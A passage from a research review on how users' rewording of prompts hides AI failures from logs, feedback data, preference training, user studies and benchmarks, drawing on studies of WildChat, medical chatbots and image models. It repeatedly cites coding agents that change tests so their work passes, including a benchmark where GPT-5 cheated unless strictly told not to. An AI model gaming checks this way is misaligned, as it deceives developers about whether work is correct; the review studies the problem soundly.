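The value of v may also differ between the two kinds of request. A developer who wrote "do not change the tests" and then finds a changed test can point to an explicit instruction, and may complain more readily than one who never mentioned tests. But people who blame their own prompts for bad answers may complain less.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on what the value would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply this idea to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, so a simple average can make a system look much worse than it is. For one commercial system they cite, the estimated share of good answers was 34% before correction and 83% after. Rewording, by contrast, makes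 a system look better than it is. The two errors could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

Morandi and Viswanathan's correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates how good the answers are within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of rated ones. To test it, they took 10,232 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated only some answers, mostly bad ones. By those scores, 62% of the answers were good. The simple average of the simulated ratings gave 26%, and the best version of the correction gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

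That version needed rough outside estimates of how often satisfied users leave a rating and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Versions without these estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points, because many combinations of answer quality and rating habits fit the same ratings equally well. Rewording creates the same problem. Many combinations of f, g, a and v fit the same log, so an evaluator needs outside information to choose between them.

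But the rewording problem is also worse in one respect. Unrated conversations are still in the log, whereas when people reword a request before sending it, the log has no record of their natural wording to reweight.

### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof's study is the best evidence on this question. They found failures in 62,557 (63%) of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

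| Type of failure | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Gave no overt sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | Corrected the model, complained or restated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

The 21% value for v combines the visible and mixed conversations. It is slightly too high, because users in the mixed conversations also missed something.

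To label the conversations, three language models first tagged each one, message by message, with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether anything had gone wrong and whether the user had reacted.

Potts and Sudhof had the model that makes the final decision work from a report, without seeing the conversation, because this method produced the most agreement. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of judgements about failures when they both worked from the report, and on 86% when they read the conversations directly. But two models that read the same report will tend to agree even if the report is wrong. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed less about some of the tags behind the report. Their kappa score for whether an answer contained a factual error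 was only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These scores also compare the models with each other, not with people. Potts and Sudhof read conversations themselves to develop their categories, but they note that checking even one conversation properly can take a lot of research. The 63% is therefore a rough figure. It also depends on their definition of failure, which includes competent answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant.

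The 79% figure depends heavily on how people use chatbots. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Any failure in those conversations is invisible almost by definition, since the user wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. If v were 50% in the invented example, the failure rate in the log would be 9% instead of 3.8%.

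Some of the users who sent one message and left may have reworded the request and tried again in a new chat. Potts and Sudhof count a failure as visible if the user restates the request in the same conversation. If the user restates it in a new chat, they count an invisible failure in the first conversation and, if the new wording works, no failure in the second. They labelled each conversation separately, so their results can't show how often this happened. The most common type of invisible failure in their study was the "walkaway", where the user stops replying before the problem is resolved, and some of these users may have then succeeded in a new chat.

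None of this measures failures that users prevented. The study correctly counts a conversation as having no failure if it went well because the user had written "do not make things up". In the formula, the study estimates v and everything inside the square brackets, but it doesn't separate f, g and a. A high rate of invisible failures shows that users often don't report problems, but not that they are working around them. Many of these users probably never noticed that anything was wrong.

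The study also left out conversations in which the model immediately refused and nothing else happened, along with those that WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Most of the immediate refusals were responses to invalid input, so there was little to analyse. But people also reword requests to avoid unnecessary refusals, and the study provides little evidence about those. The effect on the overall figures is probably small, because Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled.

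It is less clear how well the figures apply to other people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat users' chatbot use most closely resembles that of the most active Bing Copilot users. Such users may spot bad answers sooner, but they have also had more practice avoiding them, so both v and a could be higher for them than for the general public.

#### Newer models, old prompts

Potts and Sudhof checked whether their results still held by giving 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four later models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original models to under 10%. More capable models have come out since, so the rate may now be lower still.

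This comparison used identical prompts, so the improvement must come from the models, whereas the decline in complaints about coding agents could have come from better agents or better prompts. But the prompts date from 2023 and 2024, and some may contain workarounds for faults that only the old models had. The result therefore shows how often new models fail on old wording, and people may phrase the same requests differently now.

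Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this is very weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers. The rate of under 10% may also be slightly too low. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their method benefits from an annotator much more capable than the models it judges, but in this test Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself.

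#### Feedback without a message

Developers could raise v by measuring reactions that users don't put into words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 59 paid workers asked chatbots a total of 1,336 questions while researchers recorded their mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. A reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, was right 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% when these signals were added.

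That is a modest gain, and few people would want a chatbot to track their eyes. But it shows that silent users still give some signs of disappointment. If developers could detect every silent disappointment this way, v would be 100%, and the log in the invented example would show a failure rate of 18%. It still wouldn't show 30%, because users don't react to failures that their wording prevented.

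### What preference training compares

Judging from how the training works, rewording probably also affects what models learn from people's choices between answers, but no experiment has shown this.

A common way to train a reward model on preference comparisons is to give each of the two answers, A and B, a score, r, and assume that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

where x is the prompt. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. The important detail is that x is the same in both scores. Each choice teaches the reward model which of two answers is better for that exact wording, and never how an answer to one wording compares with an answer to another.

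If the prompt is "Fix the shipping bug. Do not change the tests," both answers will usually leave the tests alone. The person then chooses between them for another reason, perhaps a clearer explanation, and the reward model learns about clarity. To learn that an agent shouldn't change tests, it would need comparisons where one answer changed the tests and the other didn't. Those comparisons come mostly from prompts without the prohibition.

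The reward model learns to avoid a failure only from pairs in which one answer fails and the other succeeds. With the invented failure rates of 30% for natural wording and 10% for reworded prompts, and assuming the two answers are independent, this happens in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs for natural wording and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% for reworded prompts. If 60% of prompts are reworded, the overall share is about 28%, which is a third lower than with natural wording alone but still leaves many useful pairs. If a workaround cuts the failure rate to 1%, however, only about 2% of pairs for reworded prompts are useful. The more effective a workaround is, the less training on those prompts helps the model do without it.

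A model trained on reworded prompts can still learn to obey the added clause. An agent that learns to leave tests alone when told to might also become less likely to change them when the prompt doesn't mention them. It might equally learn to leave them alone only when told to. The result probably depends on the model and the rest of its training. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the clauses in its prompts and one without.

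Ratings, which OpenAI has also used in training, have a similar weakness. If a developer tells a model not to change the tests and then gives its repair a thumbs-up, the rating counts entirely in the model's favor, even though the instruction was part of the reason the model left the tests alone.

Rewording does limited damage as long as the training data still includes enough naturally worded prompts. New users who haven't learned any workarounds keep supplying them, and companies can write prompts themselves or have annotators write them. The problem would be most serious for tasks that only experienced users attempt, such as long jobs for coding agents, where nearly every prompt might come with a file of rules.

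### Are users' corrections any use?

Rewording removes some complaints from conversations, which matters mainly if those complaints are useful for improving models. Researchers disagree about how useful they are.

Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the first in 108 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, looking for implicit feedback. More than half of the later messages contained it, and nearly all of it was negative. One of their categories is rephrasing, where the user rewords an earlier request to get a better answer, so this research already counts some rewording as a sign of failure.

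Finding the feedback automatically was harder. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught only 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Today's models would surely do better, but a company that relied on a detector like this would miss most of the complaints its users did make.

Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training a model to produce more of what users praised could therefore make it less safe.

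Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. For requests that had gone wrong, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one from scratch and one using the user's complaint. When a reward model scored both answers based only on the original request, the answer that used the complaint scored higher in 19% of cases. When the complaint was also included in the reward model's input, that answer scored higher in 48% of cases, so using the complaint still gave no advantage.

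Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the new answers. Training on answers that used complaints from WildChat gave higher scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, than training on answers written from scratch. Vicuna-7B, one of the models, scored 6.86 out of 10 instead of 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the answers that used complaints led to lower scores. Vicuna scored 23.4 instead of 28.0, and the other model's score dropped much more. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

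#### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was sound and the automatic judges were at fault. They collected 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the answers that prompted them, both with and without seeing the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision addressed the problem.

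| Model that revised the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (much smaller) | 26% | 53% |

In some cases, only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without being told the complaint, it should have preferred the fixed one every time. It did so in only 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it preferred the revision that still had the problem or called it a tie.

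Don-Yehiya and colleagues give two reasons. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style, which judges tend to like. Judges also have trouble seeing errors they couldn't fix on their own. The researchers tested the second explanation by planting errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, recognised the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the planted error unaided and in 72% of cases where it needed help.

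The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. A human checker and the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (kappa 0.24). A model that has seen a complaint will also tend to write an answer that visibly responds to it, and the automatic check may count this as a fix even if the complaint was mistaken.

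The papers also disagree partly because they selected feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of complaints that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. They give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That tells the model how to help this person, but the model shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on all kinds of negative feedback.

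The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model fix the answer that prompted it. They expect complaints to help in training too, but didn't test that. Liu and colleagues trained models, but measured the results with the kind of automatic judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues distrust. It seems fairly safe to conclude that complaints contain useful information and that developers can easily waste it.

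Even vague complaints helped Qwen fix planted errors. It fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. A user who says "that's wrong" and leaves therefore gives developers useful information that they don't get from a user who silently rewords the request next time.

The weakness in judges is another reason to suspect that Potts and Sudhof's figure of under 10% for newer models is too low. If Opus 4.6 has trouble detecting errors that it couldn't have avoided, it will miss some of the failures in its own answers.

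### The trace that rewording leaves

The best argument against worrying about rewording is that people rarely start with a workaround. They try the natural wording, get a bad answer and change the request. If they do this in the same conversation, the log contains the original request, the failure and the wording that fixed it, which is more information than a thumbs-down would provide.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, showed that a model can learn directly from such exchanges, without anyone labelling them. Their method relies on the fact that a model usually gives a better answer once it has seen the user's next message. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) in its original answer, the method compares how likely the model is to write it with and without knowing what the user said next:

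A = log [ P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ]

If A is negative, the word looks like a mistake in light of the next message, and training makes the model less likely to write it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Given that reply, the model is less likely to write the words after "YES", so training discourages them. The next time someone asks for a one-word answer, the model should be more likely to give one without a reminder.

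The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained signs of feedback. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges responses to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on hard maths and coding prompts. The improvements were small, but they came from ordinary conversations that companies already have in large numbers.

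However, the method needs a next message. The selected collection originally had about 20,000 conversations, and the researchers had to drop around 6,000 because they consisted of one prompt and one answer. If the user does write again but changes the subject, A is close to zero for every word, and occasionally slightly positive. So when a user gives up on a bad answer and moves on to something else, the model learns almost nothing from it, or training even slightly reinforces the bad answer.

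The same applies when a workaround is already in the first message. Suppose the user has learned from the exchange about water and now writes "Answer with one word, YES or NO, and no explanation." The model complies and the user moves on. The conversation contains no failure or correction, so training on it does nothing to help the next person who asks the question more simply. Tang and colleagues relied on developers' complaints to study coding agents, and they acknowledge that cases developers silently worked around are "absent from the logs".

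#### How much the first failure reveals

Each user may still leave a trace when they first run into the problem. These traces should be enough for developers to learn that the failure exists, but they can be very misleading about how common it is.

Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 requests, the system fails on 30% of naturally worded requests, and everyone permanently switches to a workaround after their first failure. Almost everyone will have exactly one failure with natural wording, for a total of about 1,000. If users signal 21% of these failures, developers will learn of about 210. If nobody had learned the workaround, there would have been 30,000 failures and 6,300 signals.

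Now suppose that the system fails on only 5% of naturally worded requests. Over 100 requests, 99.4% of people will still run into at least one failure and switch wording, and developers will receive 209 complaints. That is practically the same number as for a system that fails six times as often, because complaints mostly reflect how many people have learned the workaround. People learn it after about 20 requests on average with this system, and after about 3 with the less reliable one. Developers could work out the true failure rate from this difference only if they could follow each user from the first request and see when the wording changed.

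Real people don't learn this neatly. Some need several failures before they change how they ask, and some never change. Others get their workarounds from a friend, a forum or a colleague's instruction file, and may never experience the failure themselves, in which case their feedback won't record it.

#### How quickly wording settles

Some evidence suggests that people form their prompting habits early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the first messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated what people asked for from the general wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests and rarely tried new ones after that. Different users settled on different phrasings,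 which suggests that they weren't all discovering one wording that worked best.

If workarounds become habits this quickly, most of a regular user's first messages will already contain them. But the study didn't measure attempts to avoid failures. Its clearest examples are polite words and phrases like "can you", and many defensive clauses would probably have been counted as part of the task. One user in the study began adding "simple words only" and a word limit to requests on different subjects. That user may have been tired of long, complicated answers, or may just have needed short, simple texts.

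*Adopt ≠ Adapt* also found strong habits, but its results count against the idea that people steadily accumulate workarounds. Over months of using Bing Copilot, individual users' sentences became only 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The overall figures changed mainly because new users behaved differently from the start. If the same is true of workarounds, the share of reworded requests may depend more on who is using a system than on how long they have used it.

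These measures are coarse, though. A developer who ends every request with the short sentence "Do not change the tests" may even lower their average sentence length. The study's completion measure is also a poor guide to quality, since it mostly reflected whether the user had a definite task in mind.

People's phrasing habits can loosen when the model changes. Zhu and colleagues found that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started to vary their phrasing again. Some may have dropped old workarounds. If so, any failures that those workarounds had prevented, and that GPT-4 still had, would have started to appear in the logs.

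## Does rewording distort user studies and benchmarks?

The wording of prompts can affect the result of a user study or benchmark as much as the choice of model does. Participants who have learned a system's weaknesses make it look better than it will be for newcomers, while a benchmark with bare prompts can make it look worse than it is for experienced users. But most of the evidence concerns people who add useful detail or leave out necessary facts, and nobody has measured how much workaround phrasing distorts these tests.

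### How much of an upgrade comes from better prompts

When people get better results from a new model, some of the improvement may come from prompt adaptation, which means users changing how they write prompts in response to a particular model's behavior. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) provides the best causal evidence on this, although its experiment dates from December 2023 and used the image models of that time.

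Each participant saw a picture, such as a masked woman holding a red basket of groceries, and tried to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three systems without saying which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a step that automatically rewrote prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the system kept no memory of earlier ones. Each person earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top fifth. The final data cover 1,893 people and 18,560 attempts.

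The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. An image's score is the cosine similarity between its list and the target's, which would be 1 for an exact copy. Because the same prompt produces a different image each time, they generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference in length grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the longer prompts probably added description, not just padding.

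The researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows how much the average score rose compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (could easily be chance) | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to users' changed prompts. They assigned people to models at random, so the groups should have been equally skilled on average, and the model must have caused the difference between their prompts. The even split is only a rough estimate, though, because the p-value for the prompts' contribution (0.024) implies that their share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 90% of the total gain.

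These results also show how the choice of prompts can bias a benchmark. DALL-E 3 leads DALL-E 2 by 0.0084 on prompts from DALL-E 2 users and by about 0.0144, or 70% more, on prompts from DALL-E 3 users. An evaluator who kept using prompts written for the old model would underestimate the new one.

Software didn't adapt the prompts as well as people did. By default, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, before DALL-E 3 received it. People whose prompts were rewritten scored only 0.0069 higher than people using DALL-E 2, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the better model. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning, and these participants were trying to copy a particular picture. Such changes might not bother someone who just wants an attractive illustration.

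OpenAI provided no way to turn off the rewriting, so the researchers needed a defensive clause of their own. For the group whose prompts were supposed to stay as written, they secretly put a line in front of every prompt that included "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS". GPT-4 still changed 59% of those prompts, although it changed them less than it did without the line. The 58% figure therefore compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and people using DALL-E 3 might have done even better with no rewriting.

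### Why a better model can bring more effort or less

Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result with a simple formula:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompts. Capacity and skill can be at most 1, and quality approaches 1, a perfect copy, as effort increases. Each unit of effort costs the user k, for instance in time, so the user chooses the effort that makes Q − kx as large as possible. If θs is greater than k, the best effort is

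x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and the quality is then 1 − k/(θs).

When the model's capacity rises from θ₁ to θ₂, the total gain is the sum of two effects:

model effect = Q(θ₂, old effort) − Q(θ₁, old effort)

prompting effect = Q(θ₂, new effort) − Q(θ₂, old effort)

Suppose a user has s = 1 and k = 0.3, and a new model raises capacity from 0.4 to 0.8. With the old model, the user's best effort is 0.72, which gives a quality of 0.25. The same effort with the new model gives 0.4375. The new model also makes more effort worthwhile, so the user increases effort to 1.23 and quality reaches 0.625. The first increase in quality is the model effect and the second is the prompting effect, and both are 0.1875. These numbers are made up, and the gain would divide differently with other values.

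Jahani and colleagues write that effort rises with the model's capacity, but in their formula this holds only while θs/k is below e (about 2.72). If k, the burden per unit of effort, is just 0.1 in the same example, the upgrade reduces the best effort from 3.47 to 2.60. Quality would rise from 0.75 to 0.9375 if the user kept up the same effort, but with less effort it rises only to 0.875. The model effect is still 0.1875, and the prompting effect is −0.0625.

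In that situation, replaying old prompts on the new model would overstate what users gain from it. Something similar may be happening with ChatGPT, since Šekrst and Karlić found that requests from 2025 left more unsaid than those from 2023. The image experiment found the opposite, if longer prompts mean more effort, but its participants could earn a large bonus. A test with fixed prompts could therefore underestimate or overestimate the benefit of an upgrade.

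The formula also predicts that a better model will narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users. The experiment supports this, because people with lower scores gained more from DALL-E 3. The researchers found no evidence that skilled users benefited more from changing their prompts, though they had also expected this.

### Why extra detail isn't a workaround

The experiment doesn't show that people reword requests to avoid misbehaviour. DALL-E 3 could make use of more detail, so its users supplied more. DALL-E 2 users don't seem to have kept their prompts short to avoid failures either, since the DALL-E 3 users' longer prompts did no worse on DALL-E 2 than the short ones.

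Adding a defensive clause such as "Do not change the tests" to every prompt in a benchmark would shrink the measured gap between an agent that tampers with tests and one that doesn't, because the clause should help with the first and make little difference with the second. By contrast, the extra detail in DALL-E 3 users' prompts widened the gap between the image models.

Participants also used only one model, in a single short session, so unlike regular users, they hadn't developed habits with one version before trying the next. In OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, people who get the new model may keep adding clauses that the old one needed. If the new model does well, the company can't tell from these results whether it would do as well without those clauses.

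### Whose prompts a test represents

In the invented example from earlier, requests fail 30% of the time in natural wording and 10% of the time with workarounds. At those rates, a study of practised participants would find only a third of the failure rate that newcomers will face, and a benchmark in natural wording would find three times the rate that practised users face.

Some benchmarks include workarounds in their prompts. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. GPT-5 almost never cheated when given the strictest one. If they had tried only that prompt, developers who write short requests would have had little warning that the same model might cheat when given theirs.

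A benchmark with short prompts may represent many experienced users as well as newcomers. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 44% of experienced users prefer simple, direct prompts and only around 20% use advanced strategies. But these categories are too broad to show how many people add a short prohibition to an otherwise simple request.

Giving every model the same prompt favours whichever model the prompt's writer had in mind. For example, an instruction to double-check may help older models but makes Claude Opus 5 check too much. Evaluators could instead write the best prompt they can for each model, but then the scores would partly reflect how much work they put into each prompt.

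### Benchmark scores and real users' results

#### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared how well chatbots did alone with how well people did using them. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

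When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them chose it in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The gap for conditions is about 60 percentage points, and what people typed can explain less than half of it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. The other 34 points come from participants leaving the right suggestion out of their final answers. This isn't surprising, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

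Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person seems to have held back information on purpose to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. Two other users sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

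Scores on a standard medical benchmark were a poor guide to these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions, taken from medical licensing exams, about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients also predicted people's results poorly.

These participants mostly told the models too little, rather than working around faults they knew about. But the trial shows how experts' wording can make a system look better than it is. A doctor who writes a benchmark question has already decided which facts matter, while a patient may not know to mention a missed insulin injection.

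In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a clinically usable description. They tested three models available in July 2026, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four made-up patients whose first messages were vague or misleading. One patient wrote "leg sore maybe pulled it" and later described signs of a blood clot. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to ask questions first, this happened in none of the 12.

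Advice that comes too early isn't always dangerous. Even without the system prompt, the models corrected the patient's risky plan in 8 of the 9 conversations that included one. The new instruction also didn't guarantee good questions. Only one of the three models given it asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without it. Hua and colleagues ran each combination only once. Still, their results suggest that newer models haven't entirely overcome the problem the Oxford trial found.

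How much a patient's wording matters also depends on how the system runs the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini. One version let users decide what to mention, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information. The researchers checked the chatbot's list of possible conditions against the diagnoses some participants had received from clinicians. The versions that asked for more were on average 27.57% more accurate.

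A practised user might offer the same details without being asked. If Breda and colleagues had recruited only practised users, they might have found little difference between the versions and concluded that the questions weren't worth the extra time.

#### Exam questions

MedQA questions and the Oxford scenarios are different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in results. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by giving people and models the same 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, taken from the widely used benchmark MMLU. Participants had to discuss each question with either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, before answering, and earned a small bonus for each right answer.

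Benchmarks often give a model the full question and make it answer with a single letter. When Chang and colleagues did this, the models' scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let the models answer freely, the difference was 10 points. So about half of the difference came from the test format rather than from anything users did.

Free-text scores also exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points among people who had first tried the question without help. The scores also predicted poorly which questions people would get right with a chatbot. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if chance were the only source of difference.

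Only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, where the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers it and the user submits that answer. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations and no clear answer in most of the others.

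The change in prompts is the most likely reason GPT-4o failed, since it always succeeded with the original text. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real prompt wasn't a close copy of the question, and people often left out a fact the model needed. That percentage alone doesn't prove much, because as many as 66% of all conversations may have started with a changed question. GPT-4o's failure after a perfect record on the original text is more convincing evidence.

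Sometimes people did better than the benchmark would suggest. On questions that GPT-4o alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time, some people reached the right answer with its help, and GPT-4o supplied that answer in 49% of those conversations. The users' wording may have helped, but some of these cases are probably luck, because looking only at successful conversations selects for the model's rare right answers.

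Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed this data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* and estimated that working with Llama, the weaker model, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. Llama alone got only 39% of questions right, compared with 55.5% for people without help, so its benchmark score would have made it look like a poor choice of assistant for the average participant.

People using a model don't always do better than the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little experience of biology answered difficult questions with help from several leading models of 2025. On LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, models alone scored 60.5% and people using them scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few novices had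 found questions from this exam online, and the novices could also use a model that searched the web, so their advantage may have had little to do with how they wrote prompts.

### Participants' experience

A user study's results depend on whom it recruits if some people are much better at working with AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well each of 667 people answered questions alone and with a chatbot. People who were good at one tended to be good at the other, but at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with a chatbot was unrelated to how well they worked alone. A study that recruits people with good exam results therefore won't necessarily get people who are good at using AI.

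The researchers also scored prompts for signs that the user was thinking about what the chatbot knew. People whose prompts showed more of this did better with the chatbot, but no better alone. The chatbot also tended to give better answers at moments when the same person did this more. This fits audience design, since speakers who understand their listener accurately should be easier to understand. But each person took part in only one session, so the data don't show whether people learn this through practice.

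In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared newer users of Claude with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

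Anthropic suggests that people may learn to get more out of Claude with experience, but acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled to begin with and that people who got poor results may have left. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found only tiny gains among Bing Copilot users over several months, which makes it more likely that much of the difference between Claude's newer and longer-term users comes from who joined early and who stayed.

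The success rates are also based on Claude's judgements of the conversations. If a user got a good result by forbidding something Claude would otherwise have done, the conversation would count as a success. The difference of 3 to 5 points is small compared with the 60-point gap in the Oxford trial, but it is an average over every kind of task. It could be much larger for tasks where experienced users know how to prevent a particular failure, such as an agent changing tests.

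*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Of the 68 medical students, 65 had used language models before. That experience might explain why access helped them, when the people in Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial gained nothing from using chatbots.

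But medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a good suggestion, so their training could explain the contrast even if they were no better at writing prompts. The two trials also used different cases. To measure the effect of practising with a chatbot, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to practise first, then give everyone the same tasks.

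## What does rewording cost, and who pays?

Rewording takes time and attention, and sometimes leads to a worse result. People whose speech a system handles poorly seem to be affected most, though the evidence for this comes mainly from voice assistants. Most studies of typed requests measure the effort of writing prompts in general, without separating out the effort of avoiding failures.

### Time and attention

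Putting a request into words takes effort, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had residents of New York and New Jersey search several thousand real events in New York City for the one they most wanted to attend. One group had menus for the date and type of event and a simple keyword box. Another had only a chatbot, and a third had the menus and a search box that ran on a language model. Some participants could win tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. They also put a price on their choice, under a procedure that made it in their interest to state the true amount.

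People who had only the chatbot spent 26% more time than the others and found events they valued less. People who had both menus and a language model valued their choices about 22% more than those with only the chatbot did. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini.

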